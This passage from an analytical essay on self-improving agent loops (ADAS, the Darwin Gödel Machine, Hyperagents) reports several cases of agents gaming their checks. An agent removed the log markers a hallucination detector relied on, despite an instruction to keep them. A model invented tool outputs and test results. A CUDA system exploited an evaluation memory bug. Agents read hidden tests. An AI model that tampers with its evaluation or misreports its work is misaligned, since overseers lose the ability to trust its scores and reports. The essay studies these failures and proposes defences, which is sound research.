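The full archive seems to have hurt performance badly on MGSM but made little difference on the other benchmarks, so the effect is less general than the averages suggest. Without MGSM, the three conditions average 55.9, 57.2 and 55.8, which are too close to distinguish with three runs each. On MGSM, the gap between cumulative and parallel is about ten points, and results varied by several points between runs.

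The parallel condition is more informative for the claim about steering. Its meta agent made 30 separate attempts and received no feedback on any of them, so the new agents' scores mattered only when the researchers picked the best one. That agent still scored almost seven points higher than the best of the initial seven. The evaluator was useful for choosing among finished designs, but there is no evidence that it guided the writing of any of them.

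The evolutionary condition culls the archive before the model reads it. This reversed the drop in performance caused by showing the model the full archive. El and colleagues also consider it an improvement on the parallel condition. It did slightly better than that condition on the training questions, but its average on new questions was slightly lower. Selecting what the model reads seems to matter more than giving it a longer record.

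A full archive may hurt because the prompt gets longer every round and much of what is added is mediocre. The ADAS prompt's demand for novelty may also contribute, since each new entry, good or bad, is one more design to avoid. El and colleagues found that cumulative agents overlapped less in the questions they solved and cost more to run, as one would expect if the designs were increasingly contrived. Their similarity measure favours high-performing agents, though, so some of the difference in overlap may reflect weaker agents.

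These experiments used models that are now old. A stronger model might read an archive better, but evidence from 2026 is mixed. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) replayed 600 runs of evolutionary search and compared them with independent sampling, in which no attempt learns from another. Researchers usually give both methods the same number of proposals, which lets evolution use about six times as many tokens. When the token budgets were equal and candidates that exploited flaws in the scorer were removed, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. It led by 23 to 28% in the other three, all on the same task. Promptbreeder's comparison with unevolved prompts showed a similar pattern.

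Newer systems let the model read much more than scores. The meta agent in *Meta-Harness* can open the code, scores and execution traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did) of every earlier candidate. *EMHO* (2026) improves the scaffolds of agents that act in physical or simulated environments. Hiding either the traces or the history of earlier changes made its result worse on a set of navigation tasks that the search had used. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) added an agent to Meta-Harness that selects a parent and a few tasks for the model to focus on, and reports modest gains on new maths questions.

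A trace is more useful than a score for writing a repair, because it can show that an agent kept repeating the same failed action, not just that it failed on 40% of its tasks. But the model still has to work out what went wrong and what would count as fixing it. The more a loop relies on traces, the more its direction depends on the model's judgement and the instructions that shape it, even if the evaluator never changes.

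## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits its own code and is judged by coding tests

Meta Agent Search used one fixed program to write all of its agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave most of that job to the agents themselves. An agent that solves programming tasks also edits its own code, and its results on the tasks affect whether the loop builds on it. The name refers to an older, theoretical design that must prove a change is good before making it, and that keeps its goal in a different place than the DGM does.

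### Proof beforehand or tests afterwards

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. Its starting code contains a way of acting in the world, a set of axioms and a proof searcher. The axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the starting code and a utility function u, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates possible rewrites and proofs about them, and the machine makes a rewrite only after proving that

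u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

The right-hand side accounts for any better rewrite the searcher might find later, so a successful proof means switching now is better than waiting.

The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. STOP's selection rule provided a weaker form of this protection.

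A system that judges changes by its present goal has a reason to keep that goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this reason is sufficient. One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug through which it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the agent expects to win 6 of its next 10 games if it leaves itself alone, but only 1 if it makes the change and stops caring about chess. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which would value the options differently:

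| Agent | How it values the future | No change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming it will play as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how the change affects its play | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, the ignorant one is indifferent, and the realistic one refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will be equally good according to the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain, a condition the later proof does not need.

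This makes self-modification safe in a limited sense. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program that reports its wins. If the designers got the original utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

Zhang and colleagues gave up on proving that a change helps before making it, because such proofs are impractical for real agents. Whether a new testing tool helps, for example, depends on the language model's training and on the task. The DGM makes the change and then tests the result. Even if an agent has no preferences about its future versions, or bad ones, those versions face the same tests, because the tests lie outside the code it edits. The agent therefore doesn't need a reason to keep its goal, and designers can switch to a different benchmark whatever the agent's preferences.

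### One round of the loop

The first agent is a small Python program built around a language model whose weights never change. It has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files, which can only overwrite a whole file at a time. The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of issues from real Python projects on GitHub. The agent reads an issue and changes the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Each round has five steps:

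1. **Choose a parent.** The loop draws an agent from the archive at random, with odds that depend on its score and its number of children.
2. **Diagnose its logs.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a failed task, along with the hidden tests and their results.
3. **Write a feature request.** o1 picks one improvement to the agent's general coding ability and describes it in the form of a GitHub issue.
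4. **Edit the code.** The parent works on this issue as it would on any other, except that the code it changes is its own. The result is the child.
5. **Test the child.** The child attempts 10 tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent.

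The diagnosis sometimes starts from a goal the designers wrote instead of a failed task. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalysed the DGM's public logs and described three such goals: avoid empty patches, deal with randomness in the model's output, and stay within the model's context limit. When a parent qualifies for all three, the SWE-bench loop picks one of them with probability 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%.

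### How the score affects the choice of parent

An agent i that solves a share αᵢ of its tasks and has nᵢ children able to edit code gets the weight

wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(αᵢ − α₀))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ), with λ = 10 and α₀ = 0.5.

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents from the agents without a perfect score. It weights each of these agents by multiplying two factors, one that rises with the agent's score and one that falls as the agent has more children. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible agents.

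Compare an agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has no children with one that solves 50% and has four:

- low scorer: 1/(1 + e³) × 1 ≈ 0.047
- high scorer: 1/(1 + e⁰) × 1/5 = 0.100

The high scorer is about twice as likely as the low scorer to be the next parent. Before it had any children, it was more than ten times as likely, and once it has ten, the low scorer will be more likely.

The parameter λ determines whether a high score makes an agent more likely to be chosen as a parent. At λ = 0 scores would not affect the choice, and a negative λ would favour agents with low scores.

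### Results, and what happens without selection

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations, and its best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a second experiment on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winning agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search. Some drop is normal when researchers pick the agent with the best of many noisy scores and then test it again. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks used in the search, so it is probably slightly inflated.

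The improvements were ordinary software engineering. For example, the agents learned to view part of a file and replace a single passage, or to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Two agents in the winning SWE-bench lineage had scored lower than their parents, so a rule that discarded every agent that scored below its parent would have ended that lineage early.

Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

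| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive is the most informative for the claim about steering. It used the same benchmark, diagnosis step and language model as the full DGM, and it also required that agents could edit code. But every working child replaced its parent regardless of its score, so the loop measured performance without selecting for it. Its SWE-bench score rose by only three points in 80 iterations, and its Polyglot score didn't rise.

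This is good evidence that the direction comes from acting on the scores, but removing the archive also prevents the loop from returning to an earlier agent after a bad edit. A run that kept the archive and set λ to 0 would separate the two effects, but the published ablations don't include one.

The version in which the original agent makes every edit tests whether better coding agents are also better at improving themselves. The full DGM beat it by 11 points on SWE-bench. In the full DGM, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent did all the editing. Rong He finds no sign that higher-scoring parents produced larger gains, so the advantage may come from more usable children rather than better ideas. But self-editing alone can't explain the higher share of usable children, because the version without an archive also edited itself, and only 32.5%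 of its children were usable.

The SWE-bench comparison appears to use one run per version, and a run of the full DGM cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is less likely to be due to chance.

### What the diagnosis contributes

The diagnosis step might also steer the loop, since it tells the agent what to change. Rong He tested this using the DGM's random choice of a failed task. If the diagnosis aims an edit at that failure, the child should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed. Across 145 edits, children solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the others 11.6%. The test had about an 89% chance of detecting an eight-point advantage for the chosen task.

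The diagnosis may still have been useful. o1 is prompted to propose a general improvement, and an edit that helped equally with every failure would show no advantage on the chosen task. But the average edit did not help much. Out of 58 tasks in the main SWE-bench run, a typical child solved about seven that its parent had failed and failed about six that its parent had solved.

Selection can turn such edits into a large improvement. Rong He simulated the DGM using its real rules for choosing parents and edits that were, on average, as likely to hurt as to help. The median best score was 51%, compared with 50% in the actual run. Because the simulation's noise levels and spread of edit effects come from the same logs, it shows only that selection could account for the result, and the diagnosis may also have contributed.

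The designers' goals may have affected what kind of change was made more than how useful it was. Among children that worked and completed at least 50 tasks, every child with the empty-patch goal submitted fewer empty patches than its parent, but their scores rose no more than other children's. The evidence that the goal had any effect was weak when He also counted the attempts that produced no such child.

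### The fixed parts, and which of them carry direction

The agents cannot change the archive or the way the loop picks parents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* counts the DGM among systems that hold their evaluation criterion fixed outside the loop. The DGM repository keeps the evaluation code and the outer loop in separate files from the agent. One line in the DGM paper's ethics statement seems to contradict this by including "evaluation harnesses" in the scope of self-improvement, but the wording is probably loose, because in the paper's pseudocode the outer loop evaluates each child after the edit.

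| Fixed part | What it does to the search |
|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks and hidden tests | Give each agent a score |
| Preference for high-scoring parents | Makes a higher score the direction of the search |
| Preference for parents with few children | Spreads attempts across the archive |
| Requirement that agents can edit code | Removes agents that couldn't continue the loop |
| Diagnosis model and its prompt | Determine what kinds of change the agents attempt |
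| Language model's weights | Limit which changes the agents can make successfully |

The scoring function directs this loop together with the preferences for high-scoring parents and for parents with few children. The last preference doesn't favour any particular ability, but it affects how far the search gets. A search that always chose the top scorer as the parent reached only 39.7%.

The editing requirement favours the ability to edit code, and it is stricter than the score because it excludes an agent completely instead of lowering its odds of selection. But it doesn't push scores upward by itself, as the version without an archive shows. The requirement overlaps with the score because an agent that can't edit code can't solve the benchmark tasks either, though this depends on the benchmark's subject. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the benchmark were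 about writing poetry, writing better poems wouldn't necessarily make an agent better at modifying its code.

"The evaluator and the selection rule" covers the first four parts in the table but not the diagnosis prompt, which sometimes conflicts with raising the score. All 60 tasks in the first two stages of SWE-bench testing come from two projects, Django and Sphinx. A tool built for Django might well raise an agent's score, but the prompt calls for tools that work with any repository and discourages workflows that force the agent to use a particular tool. Agents that follow these instructions will avoid some changes that would raise their benchmark scores.

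### Whether transfer shows general skill

Zhang and colleagues argue that the DGM's agents gained general skill and didn't merely adapt to one test. The alternative was a real possibility, because the diagnosis model sees the hidden tests and could have suggested changes that hard-coded the answers. They inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. They also tested the winning agents with other language models and on the other benchmark:

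| Winning agent from | Tested on | First agent | Winning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

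The SWE-bench agent is strong evidence of generality. It did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that evolved there, and memorised answers to Django issues wouldn't help on Polyglot. The evidence from the Polyglot agent is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues also count its results with other models as evidence of generality, but gains of just over one point could easily be noise. The Polyglot run may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, the model it used for the tasks. It raised that model's score from 14.2% to 30.7%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with the unimproved agent.

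The two runs are also a rough version of the replacement test. On SWE-bench, the agent that evolved there scored 50.0%, and the one that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5%. Changing the benchmark evidently changed the agent that the loop produced, but the runs also differed in the model that solved the tasks and in part of the diagnosis prompt, so the benchmark may not account for the whole gap.

Even the strong results don't establish that selecting for the score produced the general skill. The diagnosis prompt asked for general improvements in every round, which may account for some of that skill. Transfer between these benchmarks also can't show improvement in anything neither one measures. Both count code as successful if it passes the tests, whether or not it is secure or easy to maintain. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety and robustness,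 the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. In a separate experiment on hallucination, the DGM raised its score without solving the problem.

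## When the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score without solving the problem

The coding agents sometimes wrote out tool calls that they had never made. In the hallucination experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same loop to try to fix this, scoring agents on how well they avoided it. One agent earned a perfect score but still had the problem. The researchers call this objective hacking, which means raising the score without achieving the intended aim.

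### Tool calls that never happened

When an agent uses a tool, its scaffold runs the command and returns the output to the language model. In a long session, the model's input contains many earlier commands and their outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in this experiment, sometimes continued this pattern by writing both the command and the output as ordinary text, and no command ran.

In one log from a Django task, the model invented a run of six tests that all passed in 0.001 seconds. It then described what each test had verified and said the speed was expected because the tests only imitated the real database program. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a public summary by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, explains that the invented log became part of what the model read next. The agent therefore treated its untested code as tested.

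The ordinary SWE-bench score penalises this only indirectly. An agent that fakes its tests loses nothing if its code happens to be right.

### A score for honest tool use

Zhang and colleagues kept most settings from the main SWE-bench experiment but ran the loop for 150 iterations and tested each agent on only three tasks. They considered three enough because an agent that hallucinates on one task probably does so on others. Each task had a score from 0 to 2, in two parts:

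- **The first point** depended on whether the log showed any hallucinated tool use.
- **The second point** depended on whether the agent used tools in every call to Claude. It counted only if the log showed no hallucination.

An agent's final score was its average over the three tasks.

To detect hallucination, the researchers had the agent's code write special strings, called markers, into the log whenever a tool actually ran. The detector then searched the model's own text for these markers. If it found one, the model was imitating a tool call, presumably because it had copied the marker along with the rest of the pattern.

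The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification and instructed them not to change the markers. But the code that wrote the markers was in each agent's main file, which the agent could edit.

### Nodes 96 and 114

The two best agents were node 96, which scored 1.67, and node 114, which scored 2.0. (A node is one agent in the archive's family tree.)

Node 96 came from a lineage that first improved the logging of tool use, so that the agent's code could better recognise fake calls. Later changes tried various remedies, including deleting an invented tool call from the model's output when the code determined that no tool had run. The model can still invent results, but this can stop the agent from relying on them. Zhang and colleagues judge that node 96 addressed hallucination "to some extent" without objective hacking.

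If each point was all or nothing, a score of 1.67 means that node 96 earned five of the six available points. The missing one must be a second point, because an agent that loses the first point on a task also loses the second. Node 96 would then have had no detected hallucinations. But with only three tasks, that could be luck. An agent that hallucinated on 30% of tasks, independently, would get through three without a hallucination 34% of the time (0.7³), and a run of 150 iterations gives many agents that chance. The changes to node 96's code are better evidence of a real improvement than its score is.

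Node 114 needed only two modifications. The second replaced the markers with a structured record of each tool's name, input and result. The new log held much the same information, but it no longer contained the strings the detector searched for.

| What the model does | Agent's code writes markers | What the detector finds in the model's text | First point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs its tools | Yes | No markers | Earned |
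| Invents a tool call and copies the markers | Yes | Markers | Lost |
| Invents a tool call with no markers to copy | No | No markers | Earned |

After the edit, the detector could no longer distinguish an agent that ran its tools from one that made up the results. It is less clear how node 114 earned the second point, because the paper doesn't explain how the scoring function determined that every call had used a tool.

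It is also unclear whether the model meant to cheat. A comment in its new code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers". That could be a cover for evasion or ordinary tidying, and the evaluator would give both the same score.

Zhang and colleagues report that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions, but they give no rates. Hiding the functions makes deliberate cheating harder, but an edit can still stop the detector from working by accident, and a loop that tries enough edits may find one that does. In this case, the agents could also learn that the markers mattered from the instruction to leave them alone.

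### The score counted for more than the instruction

Node 114 supports the claim that a loop's score, not its instructions, determines its lasting goal. The agent was instructed to keep the markers, but removing them raised the score, so the agent that did so ranked highest. Nothing in the loop checked whether it had followed the instruction. The limits on model calls in STOP's first improver failed in a similar way, because programs that ignored them performed better.

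The researchers could have enforced the instruction by rejecting any agent whose marker code had changed, much as Infinity Machine compares its protected files with the originals. This check would have made the instruction part of the selection rule. A written instruction can be relied on in such a loop only if something outside the agent enforces it.

The case is weaker evidence about selection over many generations. A language model wrote the decisive edit in a single step, and the loop then scored it highly. The DGM doesn't choose agents with a perfect score as parents, so if that rule applied here, node 114 had no descendants. The run therefore shows that the evaluator ranked a cheat above a partial solution, but not that repeated selection produced increasingly effective cheats.

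Contrary to the claim, the evaluator also didn't correct the loop, because node 114 had the highest possible score. People found the problem by reading the code. Sakana AI credits the discovery to the archive, which records every change in an agent's ancestry. It also says that agents removed the markers "in some cases", so node 114 may not have been the only one to do so.

### A fixed function is not a fixed measurement

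The scoring function was the same in every iteration. Node 114 changed the record that the function read. The score came from two steps:

record = g(behaviour), score = f(record),

where g is the code that writes the log and f is the scoring function. The researchers controlled f, but g was part of the agent. An agent could therefore raise its score by behaving differently or by describing the same behaviour differently.

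The function f is fixed if the same record always gets the same score. The measurement is fixed if the same behaviour always gets the same score, whichever version of the agent produced it. In the hallucination experiment, f was fixed but the measurement was not, because the agent could change how its behaviour was recorded.

The main SWE-bench experiment came much closer to a fixed measurement. Its hidden tests ran on the agent's final code, so an agent would have gained nothing by removing every marker from its logs. The loop and the kind of editable agent were the same, but the score was much harder to game when it depended on the code the agent produced instead of the agent's own report of its work.

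The hallucination experiment could have come closer by moving g out of the agent's reach. For example, a separate program between the agent and the language model could record every tool request. More broadly, Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

Even a fixed measurement may measure the wrong thing. The second point rewards using a tool in every call, so an agent could earn it by listing the same folder again and again. An outside recorder would show that each of those calls was real. Goodhart's law can therefore apply even when the agent doesn't tamper with the record.

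This affects what it means for a loop's goal to persist. The evaluator includes the records it scores, so in this experiment part of the evaluator was editable. For all 150 iterations, the highest scores went to the same kind of log, one in which the model's own text contained no markers and every call appeared to use a tool. At first, an agent could produce such a log only by dealing with the hallucinations. Once an agent could change what went into the log, the scoring still steered the loop, but no longer toward the intended aim.

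### Flawed measurements in other systems

Sakana AI had a more public failure of this sort in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer. The system evolves kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and keeps the fast ones. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it has candidates that change and an evaluator that is supposed to stay fixed, though it doesn't rewrite itself. The company claimed that the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

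Outside analysts couldn't verify the performance gains Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reproduces a statement in which the company admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check on kernels in "a number of cases". The system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologised and promised to revise its paper.

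In the September revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on the same benchmark and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some kernels that exploited the flaws had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster. As with the DGM, some of the improvement was real, but the highest scores did not reliably show where.

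The memory exploit let a kernel interfere with its own evaluation while it ran, so the measurement wasn't fixed even though nobody had given the system permission to edit the evaluator. The weak tasks are a problem even when the measurement is fixed. For example, the benchmark tested each kernel on only one input configuration, so a kernel could pass every time and still be useless for any other. Lange and colleagues built a replacement benchmark that varies the inputs.

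It is harder to say how common such problems are in loops that rewrite agents. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, had a language model examine the published runs of several systems for edits that compromise how an agent is run, scored, selected or recorded. It flagged at least one such edit in the following shares of iterations:

| System | Iterations with a flagged edit |
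|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne (an automated research system) | 29.6% |
| AFlow (a search over agent workflows) | 18.3% |

These rates don't measure objective hacking, because the definition of tampering ignores both what the model intended and whether the edit helped the agent's score. It therefore includes careless record-keeping as well as cheating. The real runs have no verified labels, and the auditor makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found about 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If a rewrite contained ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%. But Wang and colleagues designed the planted edits to resemble tampering, so the auditor may wrongly flag ordinary edits less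 often.

The audit is more useful for showing where to look. In the DGM, 30% of the flagged edits concerned recording, the part of the process that node 114 altered, although the audit covered the main coding runs and not the hallucination experiment. The DGM's final best agents had an average of 3.5 flagged edits in their ancestry, some from the first ten iterations. This doesn't show that the edits helped those agents score higher, since an edit that doesn't affect the score can also survive to the end of the run.

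## Hyperagents: what stays fixed when the improver can rewrite itself

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite their own code, but not the diagnosis step that determined what to change. Hyperagents, a successor that Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026, makes that step editable too. Because almost all of the system's text can now change during a run, Hyperagents is a harder test of the claim that the goal lies outside the agent.

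### Why the improver edits itself

In most improvement loops, people write the meta agent and the loop can't change it, so its design limits which improvements the loop can find. Adding a second meta agent to improve the first only moves the limit up a level, because nothing improves the second, and adding a third has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues call this an infinite regress and avoid it by letting the meta agent improve itself.

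A hyperagent is one Python program with two parts. The task agent attempts the tasks, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including its own code. The surrounding loop is close to the DGM's.

The starting program is deliberately simple. Its task agent calls the language model once and returns the answer. Its meta agent gets the instruction "Modify any part of the codebase", along with the locations of the code and past results, and the number of iterations left. The instruction doesn't mention scores or even improvement. The fixed prompt in ADAS, by contrast, told the model to maximise the performance metrics.

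The loop started without a written goal, so the direction has to come from the selection rule or from what the language model does by default with a folder of test results. Evolved meta agents later wrote goals into their prompts. In one case, an earlier version of the agent wrote a prompt telling the later version to study the results and "identify weaknesses and opportunities for improvement".

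### The boundary

| The loop can rewrite | The loop cannot rewrite |
|---|---|
| Both agents' prompts | The evaluator |
| Tools, output parsing and error handling | The task data |
| Memory and logging | The foundation model |
| Control flow, and the number and arrangement of model calls | The rule for choosing parents, except in one experiment |
| | The number of iterations and the time limit for each |

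Zhang and colleagues fixed the right-hand column for safety, to stop agents gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. They say every real system has some fixed boundary, which includes its objective and its hardware. This is close to the claim, but they also hope to make more of the system modifiable in future, including the evaluation. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* makes the evaluation modifiable and runs into a similar regress among evaluators.

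Hyperagents chooses parents by the DGM's rule, except that it compares each score with the average of the three best scores in the archive instead of with 0.5. The rule itself never changes, but as those best scores rise, an agent needs a higher score to get the same factor. With the same steepness as the DGM (λ = 10), a score of 0.5 gets a factor of 0.95 when the top three average 0.2, but only 0.27 when they average 0.6.

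### Results on three kinds of task

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians. Hyperagents improved from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 Polyglot coding tasks used in the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The DGM had reached 38.0% on the search tasks and 30.7% on the full benchmark. An editable improver brought no advantage in coding, though Hyperagents came close to the DGM's scores without a diagnosis prompt written for the purpose.

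The evaluator was outside the editable part in these runs, but it wasn't isolated from the agents. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that agents in both Hyperagents and the DGM could access the hidden tests and reference solutions for Polyglot-style tasks, and they saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 use them. The Hyperagents researchers confirmed the problem, though their own coding runs used older models that may not have exploited it.

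The other two tasks were further from programming. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search, the agent wrote rewards for walking, and in the final test it had to write one that would get the robot's torso as high as possible. Each run covered paper review and reward design together for 100 iterations.

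| System | Paper review, test score | Robot rewards, test score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The DGM, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The DGM with a diagnosis prompt customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, but the starting meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

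The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so the gain in reviewing skill is closer to 21 points than 71. The lead over the customised DGM is not statistically significant in either domain.

In the robot experiments, the hand-made reward function rewards height, and the robot learns to stand as tall as it can. Hyperagents almost always produced agents whose reward functions made the robot jump instead, even though jumping requires it to crouch first.

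Progress nearly stopped when the starting meta agent made every edit, even though the evaluator and the parent rule stayed the same. The loop needed an improver that could use the scores as well as a good evaluator. The evolved meta agents had built tools for this, such as records of past scores and a memory file. In one case, the reviewer was accepting 99% of papers and getting 49% right. The meta agent added a check for lopsided predictions, and accuracy rose to 63%. In one run, the meta agent wrote a target of 62–64% accuracy into its memory. This goal was stored inside the system, but the meta agent derived it from the evaluator's results, and any later version could overwrite it.

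### Letting the system choose its parents

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the parent rule editable as well. The newest agent's code chose the next parents, starting from a random choice. These are test scores averaged over paper review and robot rewards:

| How the loop chose parents | Test score |
|---|---|
| Starting agent, for comparison | 0.030 |
| At random throughout | 0.428 |
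| By a rule the system could rewrite | 0.491 |
| By the usual hand-written rule | 0.532 |

The differences between the three rules are not statistically significant. But in every run the system soon replaced random choice with a version of "upper confidence bound" selection, a standard method that adds a bonus for agents the loop has rarely tried:

normalised score + c × √(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1)).

N is the total number of children, n is the number this agent has had, and c sets the weight of the bonus. With N = 50, the square root is 1.98 for an agent with no children and 0.63 for one with nine.

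In every run, the language model came to write selection rules that favoured high scores, most likely because it tends to treat scores as something to raise. The loop did not directly select for good rules, since the newest agent set the rule whatever its own score. If the meta agents began with their usual one-line instruction, that contained no request for high scores either.

The random condition is also close to an experiment missing from the DGM paper, a test of an archive with no preference for high scorers. Random choice may have produced little beyond basic competence, even though it appeared to achieve most of the gain. An agent that guessed "accept" or "reject" in the right format and used the default reward function would average about 0.42.

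### Moving the improver to a new subject

Zhang and colleagues ran a transfer experiment to test what a meta agent had learned. They took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and robot rewards and moved it to grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. The grader receives the problem, a candidate solution, reference solutions and guidelines, and must award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

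The researchers picked hyperagents with the best descendants, not the best scores of their own. For agent i, they averaged

(αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6ᵈ

over all its descendants j, where α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations from i to j. Suppose an agent scores 0.50, its two children score 0.60 and 0.45, and a grandchild scores 0.70. The three terms are 0.060, −0.030 and 0.072, so the average is 0.034. The loop itself never used this measure. People applied it afterwards, to pick out the agents that looked best at producing improvements.

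In the new domain, each meta agent had 50 iterations to produce a better grader and could not change itself. The measure, imp@50, is the test score of the best grader (chosen on separate validation problems) minus the starting grader's test score. To find out which half of the hyperagent mattered, the researchers removed the code edits that had changed one half or the other.

| What they transferred | imp@50 in five runs, lowest to highest | Median |
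|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The benefit clearly came from the meta agent. Agents from the customised DGM, moved in the same way, had a median gain of zero.

It is less clear how much skill this represents, because the starting grader also scored zero for using the wrong format. According to one evolved grader's notes, each of the two largest classes contains about 35% of solutions, so giving every solution a grade of zero would score roughly 0.35. More than half of the 0.62 might therefore come from just producing a valid grade. The starting meta agent usually failed to get even a valid grade in 50 attempts, presumably because it made poor use of the results.

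Two further runs of the experiment suggest that transfer mainly provides a head start. In the first, the starting meta agent could rewrite itself and had 200 iterations. It reached 0.610, against 0.640 for the transferred meta agents, a difference that is not statistically significant. In the second, a transferred meta agent began with an existing, working grader. Over 200 iterations, the grader's test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and its score on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

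### What the transfer says about the goal

The meta agents had evolved under scores for predicting acceptances and making a robot walk, but in the new domain they built maths graders. If their lasting goal had been to predict acceptances, we would expect some sign of it in those graders. What carried over was their skill at improving things, and the new evaluator determined what counted as an improvement.

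This resembles the half of the replacement test that keeps the texts and changes the score, applied to the improver itself. The match is imperfect because the new domain also brought new materials, and a meta agent could have worked out its job from those alone. A cleaner test would keep the maths solutions and change only the marking, for example to match a much more lenient examiner, then check whether the graders adapted to it.

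Part of the definition of improvement was also written into the agents' code. One evolved performance tracker subtracts an older average score from a recent one and treats a positive result as improvement. This assumption caused no trouble because higher scores were better in every domain the researchers used. In a domain scored by the number of errors, the tracker would report decline as progress until the meta agent detected the error. As with STOP's seed, the code contained the preference for larger numbers, while the evaluator determined what those numbers measured.

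### Could an improver carry preferences with it?

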